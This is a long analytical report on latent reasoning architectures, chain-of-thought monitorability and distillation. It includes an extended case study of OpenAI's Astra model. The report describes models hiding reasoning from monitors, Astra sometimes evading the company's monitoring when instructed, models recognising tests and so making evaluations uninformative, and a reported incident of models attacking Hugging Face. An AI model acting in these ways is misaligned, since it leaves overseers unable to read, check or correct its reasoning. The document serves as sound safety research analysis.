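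Stopping reinforcement learning early can preserve most of its benefit. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, the first 150 steps produced about four-fifths of the improvement in single attempts on new problems and only about a sixth of the loss at 256 attempts. But in the letter-rewriting experiment, the combined steps that made the hardest problems solvable became common only after thousands of rounds of training. On tasks like letter rewriting, a developer who stops early would fall behind mainly on the hardest problems, where a lead over rivals may be worth the most.

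## Reasoning in internal states instead of words

Reinforcement learning can make a model's written reasoning strange, but the reasoning still consists of words. A developer could go further and let the model carry its intermediate results forward as numbers, which is called latent reasoning. The main attraction is lower cost, because a model that reasons in writing has to express its work one token at a time, and each token costs money to generate.

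A developer can move a model's reasoning into internal states and still train it to predict human text, as all the designs described below do. Some add latent reasoning after pretraining, and others build it in from the start. These models keep the knowledge that comes from imitation but lose some or all of their readable reasoning, which researchers consider one of the main safety benefits of imitation.

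### How much a token leaves out

At each step, the top layer of a transformer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The model uses this state to choose the next token, then discards it and takes only the token as input to the next step. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. A hidden state of 5,280 numbers, the size in one of the models below, takes up 84,480 bits at 16 bits per number, or about 5,000 times as much. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) add that most tokens in written reasoning only keep the sentences fluent and a few require difficult planning, yet the model spends nearly the same computation on each.

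The ratio of 5,000 greatly overstates what a model could gain. As Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, a transformer caches the intermediate states of earlier tokens, so later tokens can still use most of the computation that the model doesn't put into words. The restriction is on depth, because each layer can use only cached results from the layers below it. A result from layer 60 therefore cannot return to layer 1 for further processing unless the model puts it into words.

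Many of the 84,480 bits may also be useless, since two slightly different states can stand for the same thought. In *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained agents to reason partly in hidden states, then replaced each internal vector with the vector of the nearest token. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a 14-billion-parameter agent's accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 87.2%. A single token could therefore hold most of each vector's useful content. But the training had deliberately pulled these vectors toward token vectors, and a model trained with more freedom might use more of the capacity.

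### Coconut

Hao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, called their design Coconut, short for "Chain of Continuous Thought". An ordinary model turns its last hidden state into a token, looks up the vector that represents the token, and uses that vector as its next input. Coconut skips the token and uses the hidden state as the next input. A marker after the question switches the model into this mode for a fixed number of steps, and another marker switches it back to text for the answer.

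The model first trains on written solutions. In the next stage, one or two latent steps replace the first written step of each solution. Later stages replace more written steps until none are left. The loss counts only the remaining text, so the latent steps can hold whatever helps the model predict that text. The earlier stages were essential. A model that went straight to the final stage solved 14.4% of the school word problems in the GSM8K test, fewer than the 16.5% solved by a model that answered without any reasoning.

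The researchers used GPT-2, a model from 2019 whose smallest version has about 124 million parameters. The token counts below include latent steps:

| Test | Written reasoning | Coconut | Same stages without latent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school word problems | 42.9%, 25.0 tokens | 34.1%, 8.2 tokens | 21.6%, 2.3 tokens |
| ProntoQA, simple logic | 98.8%, 92.5 tokens | 99.8%, 9.0 tokens | 99.9%, 3.0 tokens |
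| ProsQA, logic that requires planning | 77.5%, 49.4 tokens | 97.0%, 14.2 tokens | 95.5%, 8.2 tokens |

Hao and colleagues attribute the ProsQA result to the model's ability to keep several options open. Written reasoning has to commit to one at a time. In one example, they made the model switch to text after a single latent step and found its probability spread over several next steps, with 33% on the most likely one. After two latent steps, it put 87% of the probability on a continuation of a different option. However, a model that went through the same training stages without latent steps scored 95.5%, so the training schedule accounts for nearly all the improvement. Latent steps clearly helped on GSM8K, but written reasoning did better.

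The method has not done well on larger models. When Zou and colleagues applied it to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the model scored 61.2% on MATH-500, compared with 83.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on written solutions.

### Recurrent depth

Recurrent depth adds computation within each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model with 3.5 billion parameters in three parts:

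e = P(x)
sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, …, r
p = C(sᵣ)

P has two layers that turn the input tokens x into vectors e. R is a block of four layers that runs r times, starting from a random state s₀ and receiving e again on every loop. C has two layers that turn the final state into probabilities for the next token. With 32 loops, the data passes through 2 + 4 · 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight.

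The model trained on about 800 billion tokens, mainly web text, scientific writing and code, with the usual next-token loss. During training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of 32 so that the model would work at different depths. It solved none of the GSM8K math problems with one loop and up to 42% with 32. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, eight loops were nearly enough to reach its best score.

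After 180 billion tokens, the looped model solved 10.2% of GSM8K problems, against 2.2% for a matching model that ran the block only once. The second model used about a sixteenth as many layer passes per token, so the comparison shows that more depth helps, but not that looping is the best use of the extra computation. Looping saves memory because the model has fewer parameters to store, but it doesn't reduce computation per token. Pretraining the 3.5-billion-parameter looped model took about as much computation as pretraining an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model.

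Later looped models are also small, but their developers trained them on far more text. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes Ouro, a family of models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. According to *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026), the larger model scored 26.7% on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination after reinforcement learning, while an ordinary Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 3.3%. Ouro used more computation per token than the Qwen model.

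Adding loops to a finished model would take less computation than pretraining a looped one, but it seems to work only for very small models. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, compared looped Qwen models with unlooped ones given the same training. Running m of a model's N layers a second time multiplies the computation per token by (N + m)/N, or about 1.25 in most of their tests. At 0.8 billion parameters, the loop raised average accuracy on two mathematics tests from 44.2% to 48.3%, and the looped model remained ahead when the unlooped one could use the same amount of computation by writing longer answers. At 4 and 9 billion parameters, the loop brought no significant gain. The looped models trained on at most half a billion tokens, whereas other researchers' successful conversions used tens of billions. A company that wants a large looped model therefore probably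 has to train it with loops during pretraining or a long conversion.

### Hybrid reasoning agents

Coconut cannot use tools during latent reasoning, because search engines and code interpreters need text. The agents built by Zou and colleagues alternate between text and latent reasoning. In text mode, the agent writes tokens as usual until it produces a marker that opens latent mode. A small added network then converts each hidden state into the next input. The agent leaves latent mode when the token nearest to its current vector is the closing marker. It writes its tool calls and answers in text, and the cache carries both kinds of reasoning from one turn to the next. *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier agent that switches once per turn, using latent reasoning for routine decisions and text for harder ones.

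Zou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 54,000 written solutions in which they had marked some passages as latent, and then trained the models with reinforcement learning. Across 11 tests in mathematics, science, medicine, search and tool use, the resulting agents scored 10.4% higher on average, in relative terms, than comparable models trained by other methods. The agents also used 35.5% to 54.7% fewer tokens, ran 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast and cost 2.7 to 3.7 times less to run. The largest gains came on tasks with tools. On a test of finding information by moving through websites, the 8-billion-parameter agent scored 42.5%, compared with 32.0% for the best text-only agent of the same size.

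During reinforcement learning, the 14-billion-parameter agent did more and more of its reasoning in latent mode, although the reward favoured neither mode. It also came to depend on latent mode, and blocking that mode after training lowered its MATH-500 score from 88.2% to 78.8%. If larger models behave the same way, a developer that offers both modes and rewards only results may lose readable reasoning without intending to.

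Zou and colleagues argue that their agents remain easy to inspect, because anyone with access to the model can translate each latent step into its nearest token. They also found that a strong monitor without that translation, seeing only the visible text of the 14-billion-parameter agent, predicted whether its answers were correct about as well as it did for a text-only agent. But this test measured only how well the monitor spotted mistakes, so it provides little evidence about a model that has learned to keep something out of its visible text.

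### The claim of 50% to 90% less computation

Press coverage has credited latent reasoning with cutting computation by 50% to 90%. The claim probably comes from Coconut, which used 67% fewer tokens than written reasoning on GSM8K, 71% fewer on ProsQA and 90% fewer on ProntoQA. The model had only about 124 million parameters and was tested on school math problems and logic puzzles, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell by 8.8 percentage points. The savings also exclude the computation needed for training, which rises with every latent step.

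The hybrid agents offer better evidence because they improved accuracy while cutting computation by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7. That is a saving of 63% to 73%, which falls within the range reported in the press. But the largest of these agents has 14 billion parameters, and nobody has published a comparable saving at frontier scale. Recurrent depth does not support the claim, because each loop adds computation to every token.

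### Opaque serial depth

The important quantity for oversight is how long a model can reason between readable tokens. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can perform without an interpretable intermediate step.

A rough count needs only multiplication. The forum post *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* takes a Qwen model with 94 layers and counts five serial operations in each layer, which gives 94 · 5 = 470 for each token. If the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it performs 4.7 million operations in a row, but a readable token interrupts them every 470. Looping multiplies only the part of the model that loops, while latent steps multiply the entire pass:

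| Design | Longest stretch without readable text |
|---|---|
| 94 layers, written reasoning | 94 · 5 = 470 |
| 94 layers, with 60 of them run four times | (34 + 60 · 4) · 5 = 1,370 |
| 94 layers, with 1,000 latent steps in a row | 1,000 · 470 = 470,000 |

By the post's definition, a model reasons in neuralese if it can perform more than 10,000 such operations without readable text. The looped model in the table can perform far fewer, but 22 latent steps would be enough to exceed that threshold.

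Exact measures break each layer into simpler operations and so give larger numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, calculate that the depth of Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, is at most 11,662. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, add a rule for what counts as readable. A step qualifies if its output consists of tokens whose meanings the model learned in pretraining. For a standard transformer, their measure is roughly

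depth = layers · (4 · log₂(size of hidden state) + log₂(length of text) + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 94 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens comes to 94 · (48 + 17 + 17) = 7,708. Their employer, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that no open model with written reasoning exceeds 17,000 and that depth has grown little in recent years. Developers have gained serial computation by having models write more.

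A developer can calculate this depth before training begins, but it measures only how much room a model has for hidden reasoning. A model whose written reasoning has drifted into private meanings still gets a low value. A model that writes text continuously can also get a high value. Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer writes a token at every step but also passes the hidden state along, so a chain of unreadable computation can run alongside the entire text. The length of written reasoning also does not show how much a model is working out internally. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two Ouro models on eight tasks and found that, on most tasks, the models wrote about the same amount regardless of the number of loops.

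### Whether the gains will be large enough

Most technical objections to latent reasoning concern training. Pretraining is fast because a transformer processes every position in a passage at once. If each position needs the finished hidden state of the one before it, the model has to process the positions one at a time. Coconut has this problem, since training with n latent steps takes n + 1 passes through the model. Recurrent-depth models avoid it because they can run all positions through each loop together.

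Wang and colleagues found a partial solution for designs that pass states from token to token. Their 1-billion-parameter model processes a passage normally, shifts the resulting states one position to the right, and processes the whole passage again with those states as extra input. In one run, 75% of the batches used one pass, 22% used two and 3% used three, an average of 1.28. The resulting models roughly matched ordinary ones trained on 1.5 times as many tokens. The extra passes cancel more than half of the apparent saving in computation, but a developer short of human text would still get the full saving in data. The objection also weakens as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training, because a model has to generate its own attempts one token at a time anyway.

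Long chains of internal steps are also hard to train. Training sends a correction signal backward through every step, and if each step multiplies the signal by 0.9, less than 0.003% of it remains after 100 steps. If each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold. Geiping and colleagues limited this problem by sending the signal back through only the last eight loops, yet their first two large runs still failed. In one, the hidden states of all the tokens became nearly identical. In the other, the model learned to ignore the looped state, so 32 loops worked no better than one. A different arrangement of layers and a lower learning rate solved both problems. Wang and colleagues found that their model stayed stable through 1,000 rounds of feedback when 3% of training batches used three passes, but became unstable beyond its training depth without those batches. Models can still get worse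 when they loop too many times, and *Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026) proposes another remedy. Researchers have overcome these engineering difficulties in small models, but a failed run costs much more at frontier scale.

A deeper model also takes longer to train on each example, and *13 Arguments* observes that training runs rarely last more than six months. Developers can compensate by processing more examples at once, but this helps very little beyond a certain batch size. Customers wait longer for each token from a looped model, too. Stopping the loop once another pass barely changes the prediction can reduce the delay. When Geiping and colleagues did this, the score on a conversation test fell only from 5.63 to 5.56. Latency is a much weaker objection to feeding hidden states back between tokens. Wang and colleagues' method adds less than 1% to the computation for each token, and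 the hybrid agents finished sooner because they needed fewer steps.

People have written trillions of tokens of reasoning, but models have no record of reasoning in internal states to imitate. *13 Arguments* suggests that models may therefore keep reasoning in written language because switching is too hard. Coconut supports this view, since it failed without written solutions to learn from. But the looped and full-bandwidth models learned to use their internal states from ordinary text, without any examples of such reasoning. Reinforcement learning can then improve those states by rewarding the results.

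Standard reinforcement learning has to be modified for latent reasoning, because it adjusts the probability of each token and a latent vector has no such probability. Zou and colleagues handled this by calculating probabilities only for the written tokens and replaying the latent steps exactly as they had occurred. So the missing data makes abandoning text entirely unattractive, but it is only a modest obstacle to a model that learns from text and reasons partly in latent vectors.

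The strongest commercial objection to latent reasoning is that readable reasoning is useful. Developers read it to find out why a model ignored an instruction, to detect misuse, and to build training examples. Customers use it to correct their prompts. A commenter on *13 Arguments* adds that a model can review its own written steps, find the mistake and train on the corrected version, which may be harder with hidden states. Companies that already hide most of the reasoning from customers would lose less by switching, and Zou and colleagues present latent reasoning as protection against copying. Hybrid designs also keep text where tools and people need it. *13 Arguments* doubts that companies would keep readable reasoning if latent models proved much more capable.

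Published gains in capability are still fairly small. On three mathematics tests, the 14-billion-parameter hybrid agent beat the best text-only agent of its size by 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points, so its main advantage in mathematics is efficiency. OpenAI reportedly uses recurrent depth in Astra, which suggests that at least one frontier company has found it worthwhile at a larger scale than any published experiment.

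## OpenAI's Astra model as a test case

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Two days earlier, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) reported that the model uses recurrent depth, which means it passes data through some of its layers several times before it generates each token. This is the clearest public case so far of a leading company adopting a more efficient design that could make its models harder to oversee.

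### The report and OpenAI's reply

*Astra is hard to monitor* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main points of the article, which relied on an unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development. According to the article, the technique improved Astra's performance and made less of its thinking visible, though this was not necessarily a serious problem in Astra itself. People inside OpenAI and elsewhere worried more about developers who might push the technique further and then struggle to guard against rogue models.

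Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, explains that looping appeals commercially because it can get more performance out of a model of a given size, and many businesses complain about the cost of the most advanced models. Each loop adds computation, so any saving has to come from using a smaller model or writing fewer tokens.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the investigators had relied heavily on the models' chains of thought. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, thought OpenAI might have crossed one of the industry's few red lines.

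Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's present frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim points out that he did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, but his figure limits how much it can use. GPT-4's number of layers is not public, but if both models had 94 layers and Astra looped 60 of them, two passes through the looped block would give 34 + 2 · 60 = 154 layer passes per token, or 1.6 times GPT-4's depth. Three passes would give 214, or 2.3 times, which exceeds Pachocki's factor of two. A model that reasoned mainly in internal states might take hundreds of full passes before writing anything.

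Some critics changed their minds, including Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He had called the report "very bad if true" but now welcomed what looked like a minor increase in depth. Hashim reports that other researchers still object to any design that weakens readable reasoning for the sake of performance, because even a small step makes the next one easier to justify.

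Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that people on both sides of the argument about Astra had signed the same warning a year earlier. In that warning, Korbak and colleagues described readable reasoning as a valuable and fragile safety tool. Their co-authors included Pachocki and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, and Shlegeris called the news about Astra extremely concerning. The two agreed that readable reasoning was worth protecting, but differed over how much of it a company could put at risk.

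### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. In the main tests, Astra performed a task and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced its answer. The score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches (TPR) by the share of innocent cases that it correctly clears (TNR):

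g-mean² = TPR · TNR

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it never clears an innocent case. One that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72.

OpenAI varied what the monitor could see and compared Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol:

| What the monitor sees | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
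| Actions and answers only | Higher |
| Reasoning, actions and answers | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the fall came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more of them were nearly empty, and they often left out the evidence a monitor needed. On several tests, the gap largely closed when the two models wrote equally long chains of thought. On two others, Astra remained harder to monitor even at equal length. Its reasoning presented an answer as an independent conclusion when the experimenters' intervention had influenced it. The score for actions and answers was better partly because Astra's final answers more often cited what had influenced them, and partly because of flaws in the tests.

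OpenAI also measured how well Astra controls its written reasoning. Each task combined an ordinary exam question with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to write it entirely in lowercase. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI treats this as an early warning, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to keep something out of it. It is uncertain how early a warning this provides. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on the type of instruction and on the monitoring test.

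When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model sometimes succeeded, in a few cases against parts of the company's monitoring system. Monitors with access to Astra's actions did much better than monitors with access only to its reasoning. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could use unrelated text to hide reasoning it needed for a task. The company concludes that the danger may be largely limited to tasks Astra can complete without writing its reasoning down. Mowshowitz finds this too optimistic because innocent-looking notes can also help with a harmful task.

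OpenAI released Astra anyway because other tests suggested that it misbehaves less than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The difference in misbehaviour was similar in the tasks where neither model showed such awareness. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of test awareness in 41% to 51% of samples from its own tests, depending on how long Astra reasoned. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

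Mills (2026) writes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer as they get harder to monitor. But the evidence that they are safer depends partly on being able to monitor them. The less a model writes about its reasons, the harder it is to tell whether it behaved well because of its values or because it suspected a test.

### Whether the architecture was to blame

OpenAI does not think recurrent depth caused the increase in control. In the system card, it is "quite confident" that architectural changes were not the cause, and fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it. Three days later, Pachocki wrote in an essay that OpenAI's ability to rely on reading chains of thought was "progressively diminishing". None of the three reasons he gave was architectural.

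Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line it tries to keep between supervised output and unsupervised reasoning. Models have also become better at reasoning about, and manipulating, their own reasoning, and improved pretraining has made them much more capable when they write no reasoning at all.

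The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured this last ability with mathematics problems that models must answer without written working. It expresses a model's score as the time a strong competition student would need for problems of the same difficulty. According to Mowshowitz, AISI estimated about 30 minutes for Astra in September, while he would have expected five to nine minutes based on the model's general ability. AISI warned that the score might be too high because Astra could have met some of the problems in training. The Chinese outlet Ifeng (2026) reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that AISI's December estimates were about 40 minutes for Astra and no more than 6 for earlier models.

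That is nearly a sevenfold increase, while Astra's depth is at most twice GPT-4's. Minutes of a student's time don't convert directly into computing steps, so looping may still have contributed, but it is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Tests on small looped models also weakly support OpenAI's view. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* found no significant correlation between changes in monitorability and changes in reasoning length when two Ouro models went from four loops to eight. Astra's fall in monitorability came mostly from shorter reasoning, so it doesn't look like an effect of looping alone.

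In November, Jeffrey Wang and colleagues published a broader study, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They examined two things that make a model harder to monitor: its ability without written reasoning and its control over the reasoning it does write. The first improved as the base model's perplexity fell. Perplexity is a standard measure of how well a model predicts text:

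perplexity = e^L

where L is the next-token prediction loss from pretraining. Lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.8, for example, lowers perplexity from 7.4 to about 6.0. Some architectural changes also improved ability without written reasoning, so OpenAI's position is that architecture can matter, even if it mattered little in Astra. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models could both increase control. Wang and colleagues call the two measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

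*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a forum post from December, collects more evidence for the link with perplexity and reaches the same conclusion. The link complicates the argument that imitation is safer. Perplexity measures how closely a model matches human text, so a developer who kept the same architecture and only improved the imitation would still get a model that needs to write down less of its reasoning. Avoiding latent reasoning would slow the loss of readable reasoning but not prevent it.

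Mowshowitz doubts that rising intelligence fully explains Astra's fall in monitorability. The fall was larger than the trend suggested, and he knows of nobody who predicted it. Astra's control over its reasoning also increased over the course of reinforcement learning, which contradicts OpenAI's March 2026 finding that models' control decreased quickly with more training after pretraining.

Several other causes are possible. OpenAI might have accidentally put pressure on the reasoning during training, which Mowshowitz says happened at Anthropic. Astra's pretraining data may also have contained many descriptions of companies monitoring their models' reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies another cause in rewards that fail to capture what the developer wanted. It also notes that training can affect the reasoning simply because the same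 model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer. Mowshowitz hopes OpenAI is wrong, because a company could find and correct a mistake in its training but would not want to reverse a gain in intelligence.

OpenAI's explanation fits the growth in what Astra can do without written reasoning. It is less convincing for the increase in control, whose causes OpenAI was still investigating when it released the model. Control is correlated with ability without written reasoning across several generations of OpenAI's models, but the correlation does not explain why reinforcement learning began to increase control.

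Even if the erosion comes from rising intelligence, developers may be able to counteract it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning C is informative about its output Y. They define this as mutual information:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The method doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so it avoids training the model directly against a monitor. The researchers tested it on three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three. It is uncertain whether the method would work on a model like Astra, or how much it would reduce the model's capability. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that a prompt could make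 Astra less monitorable but not more.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI, 2026) reports that many of the properties oversight depends on are weakening in the frontier models AISI tests before release, "some faster than we anticipated".

### Restraint or a first step

Astra partly supports the third premise of the argument about competition, that a developer who gives up the gains from other methods falls behind. Pachocki calls reading chains of thought OpenAI's primary bet for checking whether its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations, yet the company adopted recurrent depth, which can weaken that check. This is evidence that companies take such gains, but weaker evidence that they have to. Pachocki doesn't say in his reply or his essay how much recurrent depth improved Astra, so neither shows that OpenAI would have lost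 customers or its lead without it.

OpenAI presents its choice as restraint. It kept the model's depth low, which a company that cared only about performance would have had less reason to do. It has no current plans to sell a version of Astra that answers without written reasoning. It also runs misalignment monitoring whenever customers let Astra use tools, which it says takes significant computation. In the system card, it promises not to accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment generalises.

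OpenAI may also have a commercial reason to hold back. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher, shares Pachocki's expectation that monitoring will become a bottleneck, and thinks responsible developers will reach it quite soon. Mowshowitz thinks careless developers will run into it too, because customers won't want a powerful system that has become unreliable and nobody can check.

Critics see Astra as a first step that OpenAI or its rivals will extend. Shlegeris points out that OpenAI can now increase the recurrence enormously. Pachocki's figure applies to the models of September 2026 and doesn't commit OpenAI to anything later, and the system card gives no number for its limit. If each new generation doubled the depth of the one before, the third after Astra would be eight times as deep as Astra. Alex Mallen, another safety researcher, worries that the change would be hard to undo, because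 a company whose models had learned to think in concepts people don't share would have to give up a lot to return to natural language.

Rivals could go further even if OpenAI stops. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, made this point directly to Pachocki, and Kahn reports that several experts feared the precedent more than any effect on Astra itself. Mowshowitz expects the slide to continue because readable reasoning benefits everyone a misbehaving model might harm, but the developer alone bears the burden of keeping it, so companies will tend to give up too much of it. OpenAI's researchers share part of this fear. Pachocki said he replied so quickly to prevent confused reporting from setting off a race toward models that can't be monitored, and several of his colleagues joined their critics in calling for a common limit.

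Astra's low depth fits both accounts, since a cautious company and a company at the start of a race would both begin with a little recurrence. The depth of later models from OpenAI and its rivals will be better evidence, as will whatever companies use in place of written reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic are both now discussing such replacements, according to draganover. If OpenAI increased the recurrence before it had a reliable way to monitor internal states, the critics' reading would be the better one.

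## Copying stronger models, a pressure toward imitation

Competition also gives developers a reason to imitate. A company that has fallen behind can train its own model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. This method, called distillation, saves the company much of the cost of developing the teacher's abilities by trial and error. Leading companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The practice is disputed when a rival distils a model without permission.

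### What a student can learn from

A student model can train on a teacher model's answers as it would on any other text. Anyone who can use the teacher can collect its answers, although doing so to train a rival model usually breaks the owner's terms of use.

The teacher's written reasoning contains much more information than its final answer. An answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination is a whole number from 0 to 999, which carries at most 10 bits. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of problems from 2024 contests. At Ord's estimate of about 3 bits per token of ordinary text, that is about 26,000 bits, though a model's reasoning is probably more predictable than web text. Outsiders can collect all the reasoning of an open model such as R1, but OpenAI and Anthropic withhold their models'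 raw reasoning.

A student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token:

L = −Σₜ Σᵥ q(v | earlier tokens) · log p(v | earlier tokens)

Here q is the teacher's probability for token v at position t, and p is the student's. As *Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) explains, ordinary training would use a single label at each position. If the teacher gives "big" and "large" almost equal probability, the student can learn this from the teacher's probabilities, whereas the teacher's text contains only one of the two words. Getting the full set of probabilities generally requires the model's parameters, so mainly the teacher's owner and users of open models can use this method.

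### Why copying is cheaper than reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model has to write many attempts to find out what works. A student model copying a stronger teacher can skip that search, because the teacher's owner has already paid for it, and only has to process finished text. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student instead wrote its own text, which other models then scored, and the writing took most of the time. Scoring with three models instead of one lengthened a training step by only 20%, from 868 to 1,043 seconds.

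DeepSeek compared the two methods on the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. One version trained two or three times on 800,000 samples generated with R1 and had no reinforcement learning. The other went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science problems. At 512 attempts per step, that is over 5 million attempts of up to 32,768 tokens each. The scores are for single attempts:

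| Test | After reinforcement learning | After distillation from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, contest mathematics | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

Distillation closed 43% to 78% of the gap between the model trained by reinforcement learning and R1. That comparison excludes the cost of training R1, the teacher. DeepSeek spent 147,000 GPU-hours on R1 after pretraining, worth about $294,000 at rental prices, and only 5,000 of those hours went into creating fine-tuning data. A follower with access to a finished teacher pays for roughly those 5,000 hours, plus its own fine-tuning.

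The result may depend on model size. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve their contest scores, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A company with a much larger base model would probably lose less by choosing reinforcement learning over copying. Copying can also damage other abilities, as it did for Gemma in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues.

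A newer method reverses the usual roles by having a larger model learn from a smaller one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a small model was trained with reinforcement learning, and a larger model then learned from how that training had changed the small model's behaviour. The larger model, a 7-billion-parameter copy of R1, performed better than it did after the same number of reinforcement learning steps of its own. The transfer took about four hours on eight GPUs. The small model was not the stronger of the two, so the larger one learned which direction to improve in rather than copying better answers.

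In both experiments, reinforcement learning produced the improvement and distillation passed it on cheaply. DeepSeek similarly concludes that distillation is economical, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Followers therefore have a strong incentive to imitate, but only while someone else pays to develop the models they copy, and a company cannot take the lead by copying alone.

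### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

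The numbers were much larger by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It gave totals for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
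| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

According to Anthropic, Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning and used the transcripts to train three generations of its Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept the replies as training data. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors.

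On September 8, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made similar accusations against six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Unlike Anthropic's list, theirs includes StepFun and omits Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

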